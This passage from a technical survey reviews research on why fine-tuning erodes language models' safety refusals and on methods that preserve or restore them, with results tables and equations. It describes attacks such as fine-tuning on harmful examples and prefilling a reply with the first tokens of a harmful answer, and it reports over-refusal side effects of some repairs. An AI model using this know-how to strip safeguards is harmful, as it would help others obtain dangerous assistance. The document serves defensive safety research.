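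In the most realistic test, Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise, using 1,000 dialogues mixed with 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 3.0% to 45.5%, and the summary score (ROUGE-1, or word overlap with a reference summary) rose from 34.0 to 50.7. Filtering seven layers, about 11% of those that LoRA had adapted, cut ASR to 8.8% and left the summary score at 49.8. This recovered 86% of the lost safety and kept 95% of the gain in summary score. After training on the dialogues alone, filtering lowered ASR from 9.7% to 3.9% without making the summaries worse. Llama-3-8B needed filtering in about 35% of its layers, which recovered 72% of the safety lost in the mixed training.

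On Alpaca, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 86.7% to 6.7%. The 86.7% figure overstates the damage because this version of ASR counts every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. GPT-4 rated replies from the model with the 86.7% ASR at only 2.25 out of 5 for harmfulness on average.

So most of the harmful changes to the filtered layers were unnecessary for summarising dialogues. They were not completely separate from the useful changes, though, since the summaries got worse as the researchers filtered more layers. Later papers that retested Safe LoRA found it less effective.

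### Putting a few weights back

A more selective deletion is to return individual weights to the values they had before fine-tuning. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, choose those weights by looking at the model's internal activity. They feed 256 harmful prompts to the original model and to the fine-tuned one, and average each model's activity at the last token, two-thirds of the way up the network. They then compute the gradient of the mismatch between the two averages. A fine-tuned weight w′ that started out as w is a candidate for restoration if

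gradient × (w′ − w) > 0

which means that moving it back towards w would reduce the mismatch. The method restores the 0.2% of candidates with the largest gradients, then repeats the whole procedure for up to 20 rounds, so at most about 4% of the weights go back. If five trial rounds cost more than 5% of task performance, it starts again and hands a fifth of the restored weights back to the task in every round.

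Yang and colleagues tried this on 125 fine-tuned models, covering five original models, five tasks and five amounts of harmful data, including none. The average share of harmful questions that the models answered fell from 33.25% to 1.74%, and task performance fell by 2.9%. Performance fell so little partly because the procedure stops when the drop passes 5%. But the stopping rule didn't guarantee that the share of harmful questions answered would be close to zero by then.

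This is good evidence that the damage was separable from the skill. The method restored safety by undoing the change in a few percent of the weights, without teaching the models anything. But most of the evidence concerns deliberate damage. 100 of the 125 models were trained on data that included harmful examples, and the Llama-2 models trained on clean data had lost little safety to begin with.

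Some repaired models answered fewer harmful questions than their originals had. In one, Gemma 2B, the similarity between the average activity on harmless prompts and on harmful ones rose from 0.81 to 0.97. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign of stronger alignment, but it could equally mean that the model had become worse at distinguishing the two kinds of prompt, which would tend to cause over-refusal.

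### Adding a safety vector

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, restored safety by adding to the weights. They suppose that fine-tuning makes a useful change δ(task) and also takes an unwanted step backwards along a "safety vector":

θ(fine-tuned) = θ(original) + δ(task) − λ δ(safe)

Their method, RESTA, adds the vector back with a strength γ:

θ(repaired) = θ(fine-tuned) + γ δ(safe) = θ(original) + δ(task) − (λ − γ) δ(safe)

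If γ equals λ, the damage disappears. Nobody knows λ, so they used γ = 0.5 throughout.

Bhardwaj and colleagues computed a safety vector by training the chat model on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, then subtracting the resulting weights from the original chat model's. Subtracting the base model from the chat model, as Safe LoRA does, would give a vector that mixes safety with general helpfulness. Bhardwaj and colleagues needed one vector for LoRA and one for full fine-tuning, and reused each for every task. In a variant called DARE, they first deleted a random 30% of the fine-tuning changes and enlarged the rest to compensate.

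The RESTA paper fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five benign datasets: general instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, plus code and mathematics. The original model gave unsafe replies to 2.2% of the paper's 550 harmful questions. Fine-tuning with LoRA raised the average to 33.57%, and RESTA with DARE cut it to 12.17%. After full fine-tuning, the same method cut the average from 22.16% to 4.34%. The LoRA vector came from English questions, but it also lowered the unsafe rate on a Vietnamese translation from 53.6% to 27.4%, so it captured more than a few English phrases.

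The paper reports that RESTA reduces task performance by an average of 2.41% under LoRA. However, RESTA without DARE removed about a fifth of the gain that LoRA fine-tuning had made over the original model's scores. Under full fine-tuning, it removed almost none of the gain.

Like the success of safety examples, RESTA's success is weak evidence about why the refusals were lost, because adding the vector could work even if the equation behind it is wrong. In later tests, some of the restored refusals also failed when the prompt changed.

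Adding the vector to every weight turned out to be a blunt way of repairing a model. Yang and colleagues found that RESTA badly hurt performance on some tasks, and they blamed the number of weights it alters. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, are choosier. They run Safe LoRA's similarity test, then blend each layer that fails it with the same layer of a second model that they have trained on safety examples:

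ΔW(merged) = α ΔW(fine-tuned) + (1 − α) ΔW(safe)

The table compares the two methods on school mathematics (GSM8K) and medical research questions (PubMedQA). "Harmful replies" is the share of replies that Llama Guard marked unsafe when the model was given a set of harmful requests.

| Model and task | Harmful replies (%): original, fine-tuned, RESTA, SafeMERGE | Task accuracy (%): original, fine-tuned, RESTA, SafeMERGE |
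|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 5.0, 27.8, 7.5, 7.5 | 22.7, 27.4, 24.9, 27.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, medicine | 5.0, 12.5, 5.8, 8.1 | 55.2, 72.6, 57.1, 72.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 11.3, 28.3, 11.9, 8.8 | 73.8, 78.2, 74.2, 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 14.2, 22.1, 18.3, 10.1 | 54.6, 77.0, 56.3, 78.4 |

On the medical questions, RESTA erased nearly 90% of what Llama-2 had learned. SafeMERGE kept 98% of it, but recovered only 59% of the lost safety, compared with 89% for RESTA. SafeMERGE made Llama-3.1 and Qwen safer than the original models, so the blended layers must have added some refusals that the originals lacked.

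Djuhera and colleagues also tried choosing layers of Llama-3.1 by how far the weights had moved instead of by direction. Harmful replies fell only to 17.4%, and accuracy in mathematics collapsed to 42.1%. The layers that had changed most were apparently not the ones that damaged safety most. This counts against the simplest version of generic disturbance, in which the harm grows with the size of the change. The contrast between the two methods may be exaggerated, however, because 42.1% is far below even the original model's score, so the merging itself must have damaged the model.

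### Preparing the model before fine-tuning

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models may prefer to harden each model once, in advance, rather than repair every customer's copy. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) presents a method for this case that changes the safety training and leaves the later fine-tuning alone.

Huang and colleagues had noticed that fine-tuning on partly harmful data shifts the model's hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer as it reads. The more harmful the data, the larger the shift when the model rereads its old safety examples. Their method trains the model to reply safely even under the worst small shift:

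minimise over w the maximum over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of (1/N) Σ L(xᵢ, yᵢ; w, ε)

Here w stands for the weights, ε for a shift added to the embeddings at every layer, ρ for the largest shift allowed, and L for the loss on a harmful request xᵢ with safe reply yᵢ. Over a short distance the loss is nearly linear, so the worst shift points along its gradient. At layer l this gives

ε(l) = ρ g(l) / ‖g‖

where g(l) is the gradient with respect to that layer's embedding and ‖g‖ is the length of all the layers' gradients taken together. With a single layer, a gradient of (3, 4) and ρ = 0.1, the worst shift is (0.06, 0.08), and it raises the loss by about 0.5.

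Each training step therefore takes two passes through the model, which roughly doubles the time for safety training. The first pass finds the worst shift, and the second applies it and adjusts the weights so that the safe reply stays likely.

Huang and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B their own safety training, with and without Vaccine, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples to classify film reviews. When 5% of the examples were harmful, Vaccine reduced the share of unsafe replies from 52.6% to 42.8%, but it also reduced accuracy on the reviews from 94.8% to 93.0%. When 20% were harmful, Vaccine reduced the share of unsafe replies by only 3.4 points.

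These rates are very high for models that have had safety training. The Vaccine model already gave unsafe replies to 43.8% of requests before it was fine-tuned on the film reviews. Fine-tuning with 5% harmful data did not make it less safe, so Vaccine did preserve the little safety the model had.

A more recent test of Vaccine was less encouraging. In the comparison that accompanied their one-example repair, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to write SQL queries. ASR was 15.4% without Vaccine and 14.6% with it, so Vaccine prevented about 5% of the loss. In the same test, a method that resets part of the weights to their original values, much as Yang and colleagues do, brought ASR down to 2.1% and retained 97% of the new skill. STAR-DSS, which adjusts the training signal token by token, brought ASR down to 0.0% and retained over 99%. Vaccine may have done poorly partly because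 Huang and colleagues designed it for data that contain harmful examples, and the SQL data contained none.

Vaccine's modest results leave open whether fine-tuning destroys refusals by shifting embeddings. In one of the original experiments, Huang and colleagues also trained models under random noise instead of the worst-case shift. At one noise level, the unsafe rate was 56.0% and accuracy on the reviews was only 73.8%, compared with 49.0% and 93.6% for a worst-case shift of moderate size. Training under random noise did not protect the refusals well, so the disturbances that matter probably lie in particular directions.

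### Restricting what fine-tuning can change

Most of the newer preservation methods act during fine-tuning and try to keep the update out of those directions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, start from the same difference between aligned and unaligned weights as Safe LoRA. Instead of filtering the update afterwards, they add a penalty to the training loss:

L = L(task) + λ ‖(I − C) ΔW‖²

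where I is the identity matrix, so that (I − C)ΔW is the part of the update that departs from the alignment directions. They describe a "narrow safety basin", in which a model can move a long way along the alignment direction and stay safe but soon becomes unsafe if it moves off to the side.

Part of their evidence for the basin is weak. They found that the direction of harmful fine-tuning is almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with a cosine of about 0.0006 (89.96 degrees), against 0.0085 (89.51 degrees) for random directions. But nearly any two directions are close to perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions. Their experiment with penalties is more persuasive. When they penalised the part of the update perpendicular to the alignment direction, harmful replies fell as the penalty grew. When they penalised the part along the alignment direction, harmful replies stayed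 frequent. Even this result has a simpler explanation: most of an update is probably perpendicular to the alignment direction, so penalising that part holds back most learning of any kind. An equally strong penalty on the whole update would be a useful control.

With 10% harmful data, *AsFT* reports that the average harmful score over four tasks fell from 35.5% to 6.9%, while task accuracy rose from 63.1% to 65.6%. The higher accuracy suggests that the method doesn't block learning, but the mathematics task is a weak test of this because there was hardly any new skill to lose. Plain fine-tuning reached only 23.8% on that task, and both Bhardwaj and colleagues and Djuhera and colleagues put Llama-2's score before any fine-tuning at about 23%.

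*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won et al., 2026) retested AsFT in a setting where the model learned much more. Llama-2-7B-Chat reached 41.2% accuracy on the same kind of mathematics after plain full fine-tuning. AsFT cut ASR from 20.8% to 5.3%, but accuracy was only 19.7%, which suggests that the model had learned nothing. AsFT was a rival to the paper's own method, and the scores are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones because each prompt included five worked examples. Still, the two results fit together, since a strong restraint on the weights doesn't reduce accuracy when the task requires little change but reduces it greatly when the task requires a lot.

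A better restraint would block only the changes that affect harmful requests. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, build one in a method called GuardSpace. Let the columns of X be the inputs that a layer receives while the model reads a sample of harmful prompts. The researchers look for directions q such that

XXᵀq = 0

Multiplying by qᵀ gives ‖Xᵀq‖² = 0, so none of the harmful inputs has any component along q. They collect these directions into a projection P and insert it into the LoRA layer, which then computes

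(W′ + BAP) x

where W′ is frozen and only B and A learn. For a harmful input x from the sample, Px = 0, so nothing that B and A learn can alter the layer's output. The next layer then receives the same input as before, and so on up the network. Harmless inputs usually do have some component along these directions, and the model can learn the task through it.

The guarantee extends to new harmful requests only if they produce inputs like those in the sample. With enough sample prompts, hardly any direction gives exactly zero, so in practice a small value has to count as zero. Even so, GuardSpace comes close to constructing a change to the weights that teaches the task and spares the refusals, which is possible according to the avoidable-loss view. On Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on mathematics, the paper reports a harmful score of 3.6% and an accuracy of 28.0%, against 14.4% and 26.0% for AsFT.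 These accuracies are again not far above the untrained model's, so the result shows that refusals can survive a small amount of learning.

Kim and colleagues' own method, WSR-Tune, has passed a harder test. It freezes the weights that matter most for safety, but changes the coordinates first. Suppose that a refusal depends on the sum of two weights. Freezing either weight alone does not protect it, because the other can still move. If the axes are turned so that one coordinate is the sum and the other is the difference, then freezing the sum protects the refusal completely and leaves the difference free to learn. To find suitable axes, Kim and colleagues collect a layer's inputs H on safety examples and decompose them:

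HHᵀ = UΣUᵀ

They rewrite the weights as WU, measure how sensitive the safety loss is to each new coordinate, and freeze the top 10%.

In the setting where AsFT failed, WSR-Tune lowered ASR from 20.8% to 6.9%, while accuracy fell only from 41.2% to 39.0%. The test was also stricter than most, because these ASR figures average over plain harmful requests and three kinds of disguised ones. On the 13-billion-weight Llama-2, ASR fell from 10.0% to 1.4% and accuracy rose from 45.9% to 49.6%. These models had learned a good deal of mathematics and still refused most harmful requests, which is stronger evidence that the loss of safety is avoidable than a low ASR after training on a task that taught the model almost nothing.

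The change of coordinates may matter less than the paper's title implies. Freezing important weights in the ordinary coordinates already cut the smaller model's ASR to 9.2%, with 40.4% accuracy. Researchers also dispute whether safety occupies a separate part of the weights. But accuracy stayed between 38.4% and 39.9% whether Kim and colleagues froze 1% of the coordinates or 20%, and freezing 1% was enough to hold ASR at 6.8%.

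## The view that refusals return easily because they were shallow

Kim and colleagues preserved most of a model's refusals by freezing 1% of its coordinates. On the avoidable-loss view, this is encouraging because the other 99% can still change as the model learns the task. Some researchers draw the more pessimistic conclusion that few coordinates needed protection because safety training had changed the model very little.

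On this view, a model learns in pretraining both how to do harmful things and how to recognise a harmful request. Safety training leaves that knowledge intact and adds a simple switch that sends recognised requests to a stock refusal. Almost any further training can disrupt the switch, and training on a few refusals can restore it because everything it depends on is still there. This would explain why safety is so easy to restore, but only where it was shallow. Deeper safety might survive fine-tuning much better, or it might be much harder to restore once lost, and restoring shallow refusals is a poor way to find out which.

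### The first few words of a reply

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared two chat models with their pretrained versions, token by token, on harmful replies. Each chat model differed a lot from its pretrained version over the first few tokens and much less after that. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers wrote the first five tokens of a harmful reply for it, the model went on to give harmful content 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens it did so 57.0% of the time.

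Training gives a model little reason to learn anything deeper. The probability of a harmful reply is

P(reply) = P(first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

and pushing the first factor to zero makes the product zero, even if the second factor stays at 1. People who write safety examples do not begin a recipe for a bomb and then think better of it, so the model never practises stopping halfway. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the shallowness to a related cause, the tendency of a model to keep its reply consistent with what it has already written.

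This also suggests how harmless data could do damage. Llama-2 tends to open harmless replies with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas task data usually start straight with the answer. Qi and colleagues hypothesize that the first few updates therefore strongly change the model's opening words, which is where the refusals are. The timing in one run on chat summaries fits this explanation well. The attack success rate had reached 22.1% after ten updates and was 25.5% at the end of the run, after more than 600.

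### Curvature in the last layer

Guo and colleagues make the fullest case for the switch, which they call "routing". They argue that fine-tuning leaves a model's recognition of harm intact but disrupts the late computation that turns recognition into refusal. To support this, they took three kinds of measurement on a Llama model with extra safety training, before and after fine-tuning it on 100 Alpaca examples.

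One is Fisher curvature, which measures how sensitive a behaviour is to small changes in the weights. Nudge the weights by a distance α in some direction, and the model's departure from its current behaviour grows roughly as

departure ≈ ½ λ α²

where λ is the curvature in that direction. If λ is small the model sits on a plain, and if λ is large it sits in a narrow ravine, where a short step makes a big difference. Guo and colleagues estimated the curvature of each weight matrix from the gradients gᵢ of N examples:

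F = (1/N) Σ gᵢ gᵢᵀ

The largest eigenvalue of F, which they call sharpness, is the λ of the most sensitive direction. They used 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and, for comparison, 100 science questions paired with correct answers. The safety curvature was concentrated in a few directions, like the low-rank safety gradients described earlier.

Extra safety training had lowered the sharpness for refusals about a hundredfold over most of the network. Fine-tuning on Alpaca then raised it 11.2-fold in the matrix that writes the last layer's results to the output. In a model trained on the science questions, the sharpness for those questions rose only 1.2-fold in the same matrix. By the formula, an 11.2-fold rise means that a nudge 30% as long does the same damage.

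The size of that rise may be less informative than it looks. Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and refuses with probability p. The gradient of log p with respect to the score that separates the two options is 1 − p, and the curvature depends on the square of this gradient. The square is 0.0001 at p = 0.99 and 0.25 at p = 0.5. A model that becomes less likely to refuse will therefore show sharper curvature on refusals, whatever has happened to its wiring. The science answers degraded less, so their curvature would rise less. This doesn't explain why the middle layers kept getting flatter while the last ones sharpened.

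The timing also fits this explanation poorly, because the sharpening appeared in the model that had already lost its refusals. Before fine-tuning, the safety-trained model was in a flat region, which by the same reasoning should have made it robust.

Guo and colleagues tested the role of sharpness more directly by fine-tuning with adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), which seeks out flat regions. After 100 Alpaca examples, ASR in the standard Qwen model was 32.7% with ASAM and 63.6% without it. In Llama, the figures were 63.3% and 75.4%. Sharpness therefore probably plays some part, but a modest one in Llama.

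### Looking inside the reply

Each layer of a language model passes a list of numbers to the next, and only the last list becomes scores for possible next tokens. The logit lens applies that final conversion early, to every layer's list, as though the model had to answer on the spot. Guo and colleagues used it on harmful requests, at the point where the reply begins, and computed at each layer

margin = highest score of a refusal token − highest score of a compliance token

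In the safety-trained model, the refusal score rose above the compliance score in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the model still had a tendency to refuse, but its tendency to comply outweighed it. The refusal score still rose through the network, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

The logit lens only observes. Activation patching intervenes, by copying one layer's internal activity from one model into another as both read the same request. Guo and colleagues copied from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one and measured how much of the gap closed:

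effect = (patched margin − fine-tuned margin) / (safety-trained margin − fine-tuned margin)

Patching the last layer from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. Patching in the opposite direction turned refusal into compliance.

Patching the last layer would give a figure near 100% after almost any kind of damage, so the 96.9% does not prove that the damage is in that layer. The final scores depend only on the last layer's output and a fixed conversion, so copying that output copies the answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, treat the last-layer patch as the ceiling against which to judge patches elsewhere. Guo and colleagues' better evidence is that patches at lower layers restored less. A patch repairs everything up to its own layer and leaves the layers above unchanged, so a weak result from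 an early patch means that much of the damage lies higher up.

Lee and colleagues also complicate the claim that safety survives inside the damaged model. They fine-tuned six models on harmful examples and found that the models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. But the same was true, to almost the same degree, of base models that had never had any safety training. The surviving ability may therefore come from pretraining. This fits the thin-switch reading, which holds that safety training didn't teach models to recognize harmful requests. It gives less support to the idea that what safety training did add is still in the model.

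### How the models behaved

The table shows how fine-tuning on Alpaca changed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and BoolQ is the yes-or-no question test used earlier.

| Fine-tuning | ASR (%) | MMLU (%) | BoolQ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 68.6 | 83.7 |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4 | 55.0 | 75.3 |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4 | 68.2 | 85.8 |
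| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2 | 28.0 | 72.6 |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8 | 65.3 | 86.2 |

Full fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered the model's MMLU score by 13.6 points. Guessing scores 25% on four-option questions, so the model lost nearly a third of its margin above chance. After 5,000 examples it had lost 93% of that margin. General ability fell along with safety, which looks more like generic disturbance than a model giving up safety in exchange for skill, although Guo and colleagues did not measure how much better it became at the Alpaca task itself. The damage also clearly extended beyond a mechanism for refusing, even though refusals suffered more.

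The LoRA run on the same 100 examples left ASR at 2.4%, slightly below where it started. It made 20 updates, compared with 25 for full fine-tuning, and used a higher learning rate, so it was not simply a much shorter run. The model could therefore train on this data without losing its refusals. However, LoRA may have learned less from the examples, and it protected other versions of the model less well. In a copy that had received extra safety training on 256 examples, LoRA raised ASR from 0% to 24.5%. With 5,000 Alpaca examples, Llama lost most of this protection, while Qwen's ASR reached only 9.1%.

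Ten safety examples restored the refusals lost after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. The repair did not restore exam performance. In a Llama model that had received extra safety training on about 10,000 examples, the MMLU score was 27.6% before the 50-example repair and 28.1% after it. But the repair examples were refusals, so we can't conclude from these results that fine-tuning erased knowledge while only switching off refusals. A fair comparison would also test whether training on 50 exam questions restores the MMLU score.

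The same repair lowered the BoolQ score by 10.6 points in that Llama model and by 13.0 points in its Qwen counterpart. Most other scores stayed about the same or improved, and after LoRA fine-tuning the repair lowered BoolQ by less than a point. Guo and colleagues report no test of over-refusal, so the repaired models may also have become more likely to refuse harmless requests.

### What a prefix can prove

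Guo and colleagues also restored refusals without training, by starting each reply with a fixed phrase such as "I'm sorry". In models fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples, this cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% for the Llama model trained on 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% for the one trained on 256. They reason that a fixed phrase contains no knowledge about safety, so the knowledge must have been in the model all along.

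The tendency to continue a refusal once it has begun must already have been in the model, but safety training need not have put it there. Qi and colleagues found the same tendency in base models, which have had no safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of requests with no prefix, but to only 2.1% when they made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model can learn from ordinary text that people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to do what was asked.

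The prefix removed 96% of the harmful replies from Guo and colleagues' variant with more safety training and 59% from the other. If it worked only through habits learned in pretraining, it should have helped both about equally, so the longer safety training may have left behind something that helps the prefix work.

Repairing a model with safety examples also doesn't show that the original refusal mechanism is working again. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tracked the refusal direction, which is the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and on harmless prompts. Earlier researchers had found that deleting this direction makes many chat models stop refusing. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained models on three tasks in a row and mixed 500 examples of refusals and harmless compliance into each. The model learned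 the supplied replies in some runs, and in others it learned to match the original model's output probabilities on the same examples.

Training on the supplied replies lowered the attack success rate (ASR) much further and rotated the refusal direction more. After this training, most of Llama's refusals survived when the researchers deleted the model's current refusal direction, so something else was producing them. In Mistral, ASR averaged 51.1 points lower than in the original model, but over-refusal was 53.4 points higher. At least some safety examples seem to add a new, cruder refusal mechanism alongside the old one.

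The switch is probably not the whole of safety training either. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separates the superficial part of alignment from the rest and finds that it makes up a large share, but that reasoning and the use of context matter too. The superficial part alone could restore compromised safety, so a successful repair may not have restored the rest. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, points out that finding refusal in a few components doesn't show that safety as a whole is a filter added on top.

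### Do models spring back?

A different theory of fragility starts from the amount of data. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models are elastic: when further training disturbs them, they tend to drift back towards what they learned in pretraining. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, so they treat training as the compression of several datasets at once. Suppose that pretraining supplied a large dataset D₁ and safety training a small one D₂, and that a still smaller dataset D₃ now disturbs the model. They prove that, as D₃ grows, the fit to D₂ worsens faster than the fit to D₁ by a factor of the order of

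k = |D₁| / |D₂|

If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the safety data, fine-tuning erodes the effect of the safety data about 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring far more.

The proof assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution. It also treats the model as if it had learned all three datasets together. But fine-tuning comes last, and the order of training seems to matter a good deal in repairs.

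They also tested the idea in experiments. They saved models at three stages of fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on replies from later ones, and later versions on replies from earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier replies gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. In another experiment, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples and then on unsafe ones. The models with more safety training started out safer, lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. This rebound was stronger in larger models, at least between 0.5 and 7 billion weights, and in models with more pretraining.

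Elasticity, the pull back toward pretraining, explains the loss of refusals fairly naturally. It has more trouble explaining why so few examples restore them, because repair moves the model away from pretraining, against that pull. If the pull were nearly as lopsided as the theorem suggests, ten refusals should not undo the effect of 100 Alpaca examples, nor 50 the effect of 5,000. Ji and colleagues could answer that the counts are not comparable, because the safety examples were aimed at refusals and the Alpaca examples were not. They could add that a stock refusal changes only a few tokens on a narrow class of requests, which hardly moves the model away from pretraining. Their own measurements suggest that the pull is weak. For Llama-2-7B on safety data, the backward loss was 0.273 and the forward loss 0.281, a difference of 3%.

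Guo and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with the claim that more safety training leads to a faster rebound. Under full fine-tuning, their models trained on 10,000 safety examples ended with a lower ASR than those trained on 256 in all six comparisons, which covered two model families and two benign datasets, one of them (Alpaca) in two amounts. The results may differ because Ji and colleagues reversed the training with unsafe examples, while Guo and colleagues used harmless ones.

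In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) gave base models varying amounts of safety training, then fine-tuned them on unsafe data until their safety scores were back near the starting level. When they repeated the safety training, the models that had received more of it the first time relearned faster, even though all of them had looked equally unsafe beforehand. The earlier training had left a lasting effect that the safety scores did not detect. Huang and colleagues say that elasticity explains the pull towards pretraining but not this effect.

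Even if fine-tuning pulls a model back towards its behaviour before safety training, safety can be easy to restore if the model retains some trace of that training. The term "shallow" is then a little misleading, because safety training evidently leaves more behind than its effect on the replies. The same experiments found that the pull isn't specific to safety. Models trained to be broadly misaligned lost most of that behaviour after a few steps of training on harmless data, and they also relearned it quickly.

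### Shallow and compatible at once

Defenders of the avoidable-loss view can accept nearly all of this, because refusals can be shallow without conflicting with a new skill. Fine-tuning may remove shallow refusals even when keeping them would not have stopped the model from learning the skill.

Qi and colleagues' experiments support this reply. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which started with an attack success rate of 1.5%, in three ways. The first was ordinary fine-tuning. The second was the same, except that the learning rate rose gradually over the first ten updates. Before the third, they deepened the model's safety with 256 examples, many of which began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful reply and then switched to a refusal.

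| Task | ASR (%): ordinary, slow start, deepened | Task score: ordinary, slow start, deepened |
|---|---|---|
| Chat summaries | 23.4, 3.8, 2.1 | 51.7, 51.9, 52.4 |
| Database queries | 15.4, 3.3, 3.8 | 99.1, 99.1, 99.0 |
| School mathematics | 3.3, 2.9, 0.9 | 41.7, 41.6, 42.0 |

The slow start did not deepen the refusals, but it prevented 89% of the loss of refusals on summaries and 87% on database queries, with no loss of skill. The refusals were shallow and easy to break, but the abrupt start that broke them was unnecessary for the tasks.

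The deepened model's safety survived fine-tuning on these tasks. Deepening barely reduced its general quality; its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Starting its reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer now succeeded as an attack only 2.8% of the time. But fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still raised its attack success rate to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the ordinary model.

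Others have found that training can change the depth of safety. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged method that suppressed unsafe replies about three times as strongly as standard preference training, and the effect lasted well into the reply. Huang and colleagues found that models trained on refusals from a fixed template lost their safety faster than models trained on varied ones, even when the later fine-tuning used only the benign Alpaca dataset. Stock phrases therefore appear to be a poor way to teach lasting refusal.

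Even the deepened model has learned only to refuse, though it can do so later in a reply as well as at the start. Refusing to give a bomb recipe uses little of a network, and it would be surprising if it interfered with summarising a chat. Safety that required judgement throughout a long task would have to use the same abilities as the task, and these experiments are not evidence that it would interfere as little.

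## The view that safety and skill compete for the same weights

If safe replies and skilful ones depend on the same weights, the values that are best for safety will usually differ from those that are best for the task. Some researchers think this is already true of refusals, and that fine-tuning removes them because the model has to lose them to learn the task.

One sign of competition is easy to measure. Let g(task) and g(safe) be the gradients of the task loss and the safety loss. A small training step of size η on the task changes the safety loss by about

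−η ⟨g(task), g(safe)⟩

so the step harms safety whenever the inner product of the two gradients is negative. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports a negative inner product in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps.

Even when the task and safety gradients conflict, a step that improves both exists unless they point in exactly opposite directions, provided neither loss is at a minimum. For example, if the task gradient is (3, 1) and the safety gradient is (−1, 1), their inner product is −2. NeuronGuard's method picks one of the two gradients at random and removes the part of it that opposes the other. Correcting the task gradient leaves (2, 2), which no longer harms safety and still makes 80% of the original progress on the task. Showing that skill and safety compete would require evidence that fine-tuned models end up at or near a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed.

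### Two gaps and four theorems

The fullest theoretical treatment is *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, by Pin-Yu Chen, Han Shen and colleagues. They define the safety gap as

G(safe) = E[−log P(y | x)] − E[−log μ(y | x)]

where the requests x and replies y come from the original safety data, P is the model's probability for a reply, and μ is the ideal probability. The subtracted term is the lowest loss that any model could reach, so a perfect model has a gap of zero. The capability gap G(task) has the same form but uses the task data. Both are in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. With a gap of 0.1 nats, a model typically gives the right replies about 10% less probability than it should.

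Chen and colleagues analyse two ways of protecting safety. One is to mix in safety examples and minimise

task loss + λ × safety loss

where λ sets how much the safety examples count. The original safety data are often unavailable, so these examples come from a substitute, or proxy, dataset. The other way uses no safety data and keeps the weights within a distance ε of the safety-trained model. The table gives the four theorems in slightly simplified notation.

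| Theorem | Method | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mixing | G(safe) = O(1/λ) + O(mismatch between proxy and original safety data) |
| 2 | Mixing | G(task) ≤ λ Σ q(x) KL(proxy reply ‖ task reply), summed over requests x found in both datasets |
| 3 | Distance limit | G(safe) ≤ Lε + original model's G(safe) |
| 4 | Distance limit | G(task) ≤ original model's G(task) − ‖g‖² / 2M |

By Theorem 1, safety improves as the safety examples are weighted more heavily, up to a limit that depends on how well the proxy data match the originals. In Theorem 2, q(x) is the probability of request x in the proxy data, and KL measures how much the replies to that request differ between the two datasets. If λ is 0.5 and the datasets share one request, with probability 0.1 and a divergence of 2 nats, the capability gap is at most 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1 nats. If they share no requests, the bound is zero.

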